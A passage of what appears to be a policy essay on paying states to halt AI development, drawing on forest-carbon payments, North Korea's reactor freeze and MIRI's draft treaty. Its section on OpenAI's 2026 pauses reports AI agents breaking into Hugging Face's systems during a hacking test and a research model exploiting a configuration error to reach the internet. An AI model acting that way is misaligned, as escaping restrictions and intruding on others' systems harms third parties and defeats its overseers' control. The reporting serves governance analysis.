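| Sixteenfold | 16 | 256 | About 350 |
| Sixtyfold | 60 | 3,600 | 25 |

Inspectors would probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but 350 chips would fit in 44 eight-chip servers. A compute cap would have to fall by the same factor every year to stay equally strict.

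If the state had instead kept all 90,000 chips, the training run would take 11 days at the threefold rate and about nine hours at the sixteenfold rate. The restart time would not fall as much, because staff would still have to prepare the data, fix faults and test the model.

The threefold rate is the standard estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes it to a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, which covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training, the first stage of training. MIRI, which favours an international halt, analysed 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. It fitted a line through the models that needed the least compute for their level of ability, and estimated that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

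In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Their estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

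Errors in the yearly rate compound over time. Projections from the threefold and sixteenfold rates differ by a factor of about five after one year and 28 after two, so a payer could not use them to predict a restart time with any confidence.

MIRI's range may be too high for this purpose. Developers may have tuned recent models to the tests, and some of these models do more computation when they answer a question, which training compute leaves out. MIRI also measured how little training compute developers needed to match abilities that earlier models already had. A halt is meant to prevent a capability that perhaps nobody has reached, and reaching a capability first may be harder than matching it later.

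All these rates also come from years when developers could freely experiment with ever more compute. Restricting research as well as training would probably slow progress. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. It found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. A strict limit on experiments might therefore prevent the advances that would shorten restart time most.

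Some progress would continue despite a halt. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which developers can collect and clean without a large training run, although they need to train some models to learn whether the data helped. Researchers in countries outside the agreement could also publish new methods. Inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to tell whether a mathematician is working on a prohibited idea.

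### Whether a pause builds up unused capacity

One objection to pausing AI is that chips and methods accumulate during the pause, so progress jumps when it ends. This unused capacity is often called an overhang. In the example where the state catches up fully, it makes 30 months of progress in six months. The rest of the world would then have much less time to adjust to each new system, even though the prohibited capability would arrive no earlier than without the halt.

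Finke gives a reason to expect some of this. If an agreement has a fixed end date and developers are confident that nobody will renew it, they can spend its term preparing to expand. The parties might then have to tighten the limits, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

However, capacity grows only if someone invests in it, and a company has little reason to buy chips that it may not be able to use for years. Its investors may also prefer to put their money elsewhere. If the Chicago team is right, limits on compute would also hold back the most important new methods. Even if the state later catches up, the delay has some value, because researchers could use it to make AI systems safer and governments could use it to improve their defences against cyberattacks.

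The objection is strongest against a short halt that restricts only training and has a known end date. It is weaker if the halt also covers chip production and research, and if developers cannot predict when it will end. A payer cannot dismiss the objection in either case, because much of the relevant knowledge survives a halt and some of it may improve.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how quickly a developer can restart when it has kept everything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

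OpenAI kept some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and error, on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

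The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that the pause lasted 11 days and that it had also resumed using these models internally.

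OpenAI had kept its chips, weights and staff, so it could restart once it judged its security good enough. During the second pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

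The pauses were voluntary and unpaid, and OpenAI always meant to resume. They lasted days or weeks, which is too short for chips to become outdated or for teams to break up. They are therefore evidence that a state that leaves its assets idle could restart quickly, but poor evidence about a halt of several years. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but that doesn't show how much of the delay it later made up.

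### North Korea's reactor freeze

North Korea was paid to halt, and did so for much longer. The *Agreed Framework* (1994), signed with the United States on 21 October, required it to freeze its existing reactors and related plants, which could produce plutonium for weapons, within one month. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and new power reactors by a target date of 2003.

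North Korea did not have to finish dismantling the old reactors until the new ones were complete. Construction ran late, and workers poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The old plant therefore stayed in place, under seals and cameras, for eight years. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) puts American energy aid under the deal at over $400 million from 1995 to 2002.

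In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* gives the dates of the collapse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2002 | The consortium supplying the oil suspends deliveries |
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart its working reactor |
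| 22–24 December 2002 | It cuts the seals and disrupts the surveillance equipment |
| 31 December 2002 | The inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day |
| 27 February 2003 | American officials confirm that the reactor is running |

The restart took at most 77 days from the announcement. The treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea argued that the notice it gave and then suspended in 1993 still counted.

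The American nuclear scientist Hecker visited the site in January 2004 and told the US Senate that the small reactor was operating and appeared to be running smoothly (Hecker 2004, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*). Staff claimed that they had taken 8,000 used fuel rods out of storage and extracted the plutonium between mid-January and the end of June 2003. Hecker could confirm that the rods were gone from the storage pool, but not that staff had extracted the plutonium. The rods dated from before the freeze. American experts had helped pack them into steel canisters, which made them safer to store but left them in the country.

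Idleness had damaged a larger, unfinished reactor far more than the working one. Staff said that it had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994, but Hecker saw cracked concrete and heavily corroded steel, and judged that finishing it would now take much more than a year. A single restart time for the whole site would therefore have misled a payer.

The freeze produced two of the outcomes seen in forests. First, it prevented some production. Hecker estimated that the small reactor made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it could have made about 50 kilograms during the freeze. It later resumed at roughly its old pace and did not make up that amount. Second, the freeze temporarily kept out of use an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms in the stored rods, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported would be enough for five or six weapons.

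At that rate, the small reactor's lost production would have supplied about ten more. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* cites a much higher estimate from Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, that North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the deal. Most of those would presumably have depended on the larger reactors, which North Korea never finished. Even by the lower estimate, the payments substantially delayed production at a plant that North Korea could restart within months.

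An AI halt might preserve less of its delay after it ended than North Korea's reactor freeze did. The reactor produced plutonium no faster after standing idle, but a state that switched its AI chips back on after eight years could use whatever methods researchers had developed in the meantime. Small groups of chips are also harder to find than reactors. Inspectors were at the North Korean site for eight years, yet the freeze did not settle whether the country was pursuing a bomb by another route.

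From 2007, the United States and other countries again paid North Korea for restraint at the same site. North Korea shut the plant down and began disabling it, which went further than the earlier freeze. The United States supplied $146 million of fuel oil and $20 million to help disable the plant. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a satellite launch, North Korea said it would quit the talks, restarted its nuclear facilities and told the inspectors to leave. According to Manyin and Nikitin, the Obama administration then offered large-scale aid only if North Korea took steps to dismantle the programme irreversibly.

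## Applying the forest devices to payments for AI restraint

Someone paying a state to halt AI development might end up offering large sums only for steps that are hard to undo, as the United States did with North Korea. They could first try the devices that forest programmes use when the forest could still be lost. The comparisons below are reasoning rather than evidence, and the dollar figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

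Existing proposals for AI agreements cover parts of the problem. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, has detailed rules on withdrawal. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of new models and monitors chips. In the version published in July 2026, MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

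*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefits that could be shared with states that do not lead AI development: resources such as chips and data, access to AI systems, and money. A payer could make any of these depend on compliance with safety rules.

### Why a buffer pool would not work

A buffer pool can cover a burned forest because the climate responds to the total amount of carbon in the air, so a tonne kept out of the atmosphere in Ecuador makes up for a tonne lost in Mozambique. But if one state builds an AI system that nobody can control, other states' restraint does not make that system less dangerous. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty would require a stronger commitment than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has limited the number of nuclear states without keeping it fixed.

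Suppose ten states halt AI development, and each has an independent 5% chance per decade of resuming. Ten equal forests with the same risk would have an expected loss of 5% of their carbon, which a 20% reserve would usually cover. But there is about a 40% chance that at least one state resumes within a decade, and one may be enough to cause the harm. Adding states to the agreement still helps, because a state outside it could build the system too.

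Buffer pools also exclude losses that the recipient chose, so they would not cover most AI reversals, which would be decisions to restart development. The theft of a stored model would be an exception. Insurance could pay for that loss, but it could not recover the stolen copies.

One reversal could also lead to others. MIRI warns that if one country leaves the agreement to race for superintelligence, others might follow. Fear of this could also keep states from joining, since none wants to give up a lead and then be overtaken. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. That control would make it harder for outsiders to catch up, but it would not stop a large member from leaving.

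A reserve of money might help keep the other members in the agreement after one leaves. Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests an escrow arrangement under which a state that breaks an agreement loses its deposit, possibly to a competitor. If each of the ten states deposited $100 million, one that resumed development would lose that sum and the other nine would receive about $11 million each. This would reward their restraint just when leaving became more tempting, but it would not offset the new AI system that the tenth state developed.

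### A safety margin in place of a reserve

The nearest substitute for a buffer pool is to set the limit well below the level of AI development that the parties fear. A small breach would then use up some of the margin before it caused harm.

MIRI would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. MIRI chose a low limit partly because training methods may improve.

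The table uses MIRI's estimates of how long different numbers of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take to reach the limit. The last column assumes the feared capability needs 100 times as much computation.

| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
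| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

A hundredfold margin therefore protects well against a small hidden cluster but poorly against a state that openly switches a large data centre back on.

The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, a margin of m lasts

ln m / ln k years.

A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and 1.7 years if it falls sixteenfold. A single invention can use up much of that margin. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at the threefold rate.

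The parties could keep lowering the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days both the United States and China would have to approve the change. A payment contract should settle in advance whether a lower limit entitles the recipient to more money, or every adjustment could lead the parties to renegotiate.

Nobody knows how large the margin is to begin with, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A margin measured in training compute also fails if a new approach needs little compute, or if a dangerous model already exists and people only have to run it. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained above its proposed limit by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. MIRI would therefore restrict further training of existing models to a tenth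 of that limit.

### What a year of delay buys

When a forest burns after 40 years, the carbon it releases does at least as much harm as it would have done at the start. But an AI system that arrives five years late may do less harm, if people have used the time to make it safer or prepare for it.

Let H be the expected harm if the system arrives now, H′ the expected harm if it arrives after T years, and r the discount rate. The delay is worth

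H − H′/(1 + r)^T.

If nobody uses the delay, H′ equals H, and the delay has value only because of the discount rate. The table sets H at 100 and T at five years. In the third column, safety research and better verification cut the harm to 60. In the last column, chips and methods accumulate during the halt, so the system arrives suddenly and the harm rises to 120.

| Discount rate | Delay not used | Delay used well | Delay makes arrival more abrupt |
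|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | −20 |
| 1% | 5 | 43 | −14 |
| 3% | 14 | 48 | −4 |
| 5% | 22 | 53 | 6 |

The discount rate largely determines the value of storing carbon temporarily in forests, but it matters much less for a delay in AI development that people use well. These figures leave out the benefits that a halt also postpones, such as new medicines.

A payer should therefore pay for safety research and verification as well as the halt. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligent systems safe.

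Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A payer could make part of the money depend on meeting such conditions. But Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to meet them, whatever the conditions are meant to achieve. A target of 500 safety papers, for example, would be easy to check but also easy to meet without making anything safer.

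### Clawbacks and collateral

A forest owner can gain at most the value of the timber and the land by clearing. A state that expects AI to bring military superiority or much faster economic growth could refund every dollar it was paid and still be better off. If it had received $200 million and stood to gain $2 billion, even certain repayment would reduce that gain by only a tenth.

A state that succeeded in developing advanced AI could also lose the usual reason to repay, which is to keep borrowing. Justen warns that a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break its commitments without consequences. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply, but is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it.

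Collateral outside the recipient's control would work better, especially if the state needed it to restart. Losing money in a foreign account would only make resuming less profitable, but losing chips would also slow it down. In the earlier restart example, a state that still had its chips, data centre and staff could train the model in four months, but would need 28 if it had to replace the chips. Seizing them would therefore give other governments two more years to respond.

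MIRI describes three ways to do this, though its draft does not require any of them:

- Countries could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.
- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- Manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

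These arrangements expose the recipient to new risks. The country holding the chips might seize them in an unrelated dispute, and an attacker might trigger the switches. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables the chips would make abuse less likely, but it would slow the response to a real breach.

### Instalments when the gain keeps growing

With δ at 1/1.1, payments of $150 a year with no end date are worth $1,650 to the recipient state. If resuming development would bring a one-off gain of $1,000, the state does better by continuing the halt. The comparison is the same if the amounts are in millions or billions of dollars.

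If the gain grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more valuable, it reaches $1,440 after two years and $1,728 after three, overtaking the payments late in the third year. The state might still wait, because the gain is growing faster than the state's discount rate, but the payments would no longer be enough to make a permanent halt worthwhile.

The next table applies the compliance condition to the gain at each date. It shows the smallest yearly payment that would make staying in permanently as attractive as resuming on that date.

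| Years since the start | Gain from resuming | Smallest payment, immediate detection | Smallest payment, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $91 | $100 |
| 3 | $1,728 | $157 | $173 |
| 5 | $2,488 | $226 | $249 |
| 10 | $6,192 | $563 | $619 |

The parties therefore have to review the payments regularly. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years and notes that AI may require shorter intervals. If the minimum payment grows 20% a year, a payment must start 73% above it to last three years. The $150 payment starts 65% above the minimum and would fall below it about three months before the first review.

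Reviews give the recipient a reason to exaggerate what it could gain from developing AI. The parties could instead use a formula, such as one tied to AI companies' revenue, but that revenue may be a poor guide to how tempted a state is to develop AI for military use.

The gain also depends on how dangerous the state thinks the technology is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses game theory to study two rivals deciding whether to race or cooperate. Even a state with an 80% chance of winning might prefer a treaty if it thought the race was likely enough to end in catastrophe. If the leader still refused, the trailing state could offer it concessions. The payer therefore need not be the leader in AI, and good evidence of danger could lower the price of a halt.

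Payments also fail if the payer finds out too late. Slow detection makes a forest payment more expensive, but with AI the state could finish the prohibited system before the payer stopped paying. To prevent this, the parties need

detection time + response time < restart time.

The four years that passed between Zambézia's losses and their verification would be far too long for an AI halt. With a hundredfold margin, the chip table implies that a state with 10,000 idle chips could reach the feared capability in 117 days if it had everything else ready. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss the whole training run.

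Suppose instead that continuous monitoring detects the run within a day. MIRI's draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the coalition has ordered a special inspection. That leaves about 110 days to act against a site with 10,000 chips, but only five against one with 100,000. Sanctions would be unlikely to work in five days. Both the United States and China would also have to approve the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

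For the largest sites, a payer would need a way to disable the chips quickly or would have to pay to have them removed before the halt began.

### Benefits that the payer can withdraw

A payer could offer services instead of cash. The recipient might use advanced AI models over the internet while the models stayed on the payer's computers, or it might rent computing power in another country.

| Payment | What the state loses if it resumes | Main weakness |
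|---|---|---|
| Cash in advance | Nothing, unless the payer can recover it | Weak deterrent |
| Yearly cash | Later payments | May not keep up with the gain |
| Hosted AI or computing | The service, as soon as the payer cuts it off | Dependence on the payer |
| Purchase and destruction of chips | No further payments, but it must replace the chips | Loss of civilian uses |

Justen points out that cash is hard to take back, whereas a provider can easily cut off access to a hosted model. This makes hosted access a better deterrent, but recipients need more assurance that it will continue. A payer could reassure them by putting money in escrow to cover the cost of switching providers if it cut off their access without cause.

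The value of hosted AI might also keep up with a growing gain from resuming development better than a fixed sum would, because both the service and the gain depend on what AI can do. This works only if the payer keeps improving its models, which would widen its lead and might give the recipient a stronger reason to resume. If everyone halted, the service would stop improving too.

A state may ask for more than access to a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project whose members might use a model through a central service or want copies of its weights. Copies would be a poor payment for a halt, because the payer could not withdraw them and they would add to the recipient's latent capability. Justen thinks a state asked to give up its national AI programme may also demand a share of power, such as a veto over important decisions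 about the most advanced models. A veto would be safer to offer than the weights because it would not help the state restart its programme.

Governments already use chips and cloud services to gain influence. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes partnerships that put American technology companies at the centre of Saudi and Emirati plans for AI. These deals could give the United States a say in how other countries govern the technology, but their purpose is to expand AI. If states were paid to halt AI development, computing power hosted abroad would be a safer payment than delivered chips, because the recipient could keep the chips after breaking the agreement.

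Access is also worth less to a country that cannot use it well. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for more investment in the infrastructure countries need to run AI systems. A payer could fund power supplies and internet connections first, but it could not take those back.

### Paying once to remove what could restart

A payer could instead buy the chips and have inspectors watch their destruction. The payer would then need neither a clawback nor yearly payments for those chips, because the state could not use them again. The state could still resume AI development, but it would first have to replace the chips.

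MIRI suggests that governments could buy chips to place in monitored sites, and buy broken ones at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for secret use. By its figures, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion.

If the seller could spend the $3.1 billion on newer chips, it might be able to restart sooner than before. Destroying chips therefore works only alongside controls on new supplies. MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, require special approval for sales of chip-making equipment even between members, and allow a cap on yearly production. Without such rules, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

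The offer could also encourage states to buy chips just to sell them to the payer. To avoid this, the payer could accept only chips on an inventory made before it announced the offer and checked against manufacturers' sales records.

Removing knowledge is harder. MIRI points to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Paying each of them $300,000 a year to do other work would cost about $1.5 billion a year. The payments would have to continue for as long as the researchers' skills remained useful, so this would be another instalment scheme.

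Withdrawal rules can also require a state to remove hardware. Under MIRI's draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. MIRI did not readily find treaties with exit terms this demanding. Finke recommends only four months' notice, but would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

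A state that wants to leave the agreement to restart AI development has little reason to give up its chips when it withdraws. MIRI's draft relies on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents verification and orderly withdrawal as ways to avoid such conflict.

A payer could also hold back a final sum until inspectors had confirmed the removal. It should suspend regular payments once a state gives notice that it is leaving, because otherwise it might fund a year of preparation to restart. The final sum would help mainly with states that wanted to leave for reasons other than building the system, because a state determined to build it would probably value its chips more than the money.

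### Objections to paying for restraint

A state that relies on hosted AI for its hospitals, banks and government offices may find it hard to refuse the provider's other demands. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that a group of states it calls bridge powers build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty, which is nearly the opposite of a paid halt. A state could reduce its dependence on one provider by using several and keeping older models at home, but this would also weaken the payer's threat to withdraw access.

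The payer may also break the agreement. If it pays others to halt while it continues developing AI, it could gain a decisive lead and then stop paying. Escrow can protect the recipient's money but cannot restore the position it lost by halting. A recipient with a serious AI programme would therefore have good reason to demand that the payer accept limits and inspections too.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American companies would mostly obey limits because US law would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored them. This is a strong objection to paying for promises, but a weaker one if each instalment depends on inspections, at least for large data centres. Inspectors would still struggle to find prohibited research, so a payer could not rule out all cheating.

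Payments could also reward states for threatening to build. In Harstad's forest model, an owner can gain by building a logging road that makes clearing more profitable. A government might announce an AI programme for the same reason. The payer could base payments on each state's capacity at a past date, but states with no capacity at that date would receive nothing, just as countries with intact forests receive nothing under ordinary crediting.

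*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing AI resources as a way to bring in states that are not at the frontier. Paying every member would avoid singling out for payment those that made threats. But most of the money might go to states that were never going to build a dangerous system, just as a rent on every hectare of forest might mostly pay for land that was never going to be cleared.

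Finally, a halt can disrupt useful services, because many of the chips that train new models also run existing ones. MIRI would keep chips running under supervision and could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It also considered destroying the chips, and estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the factories were destroyed too. But it did not think the longer restart time was clearly worth losing the services.

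The recipient would also want compensation for that loss. In the earlier example, switching off chips that provided civilian services worth $50 a year would raise the smallest first-year payment from $91 to $141. Hosted services could replace some of that value, but only if the recipient trusted the payer to keep them running.
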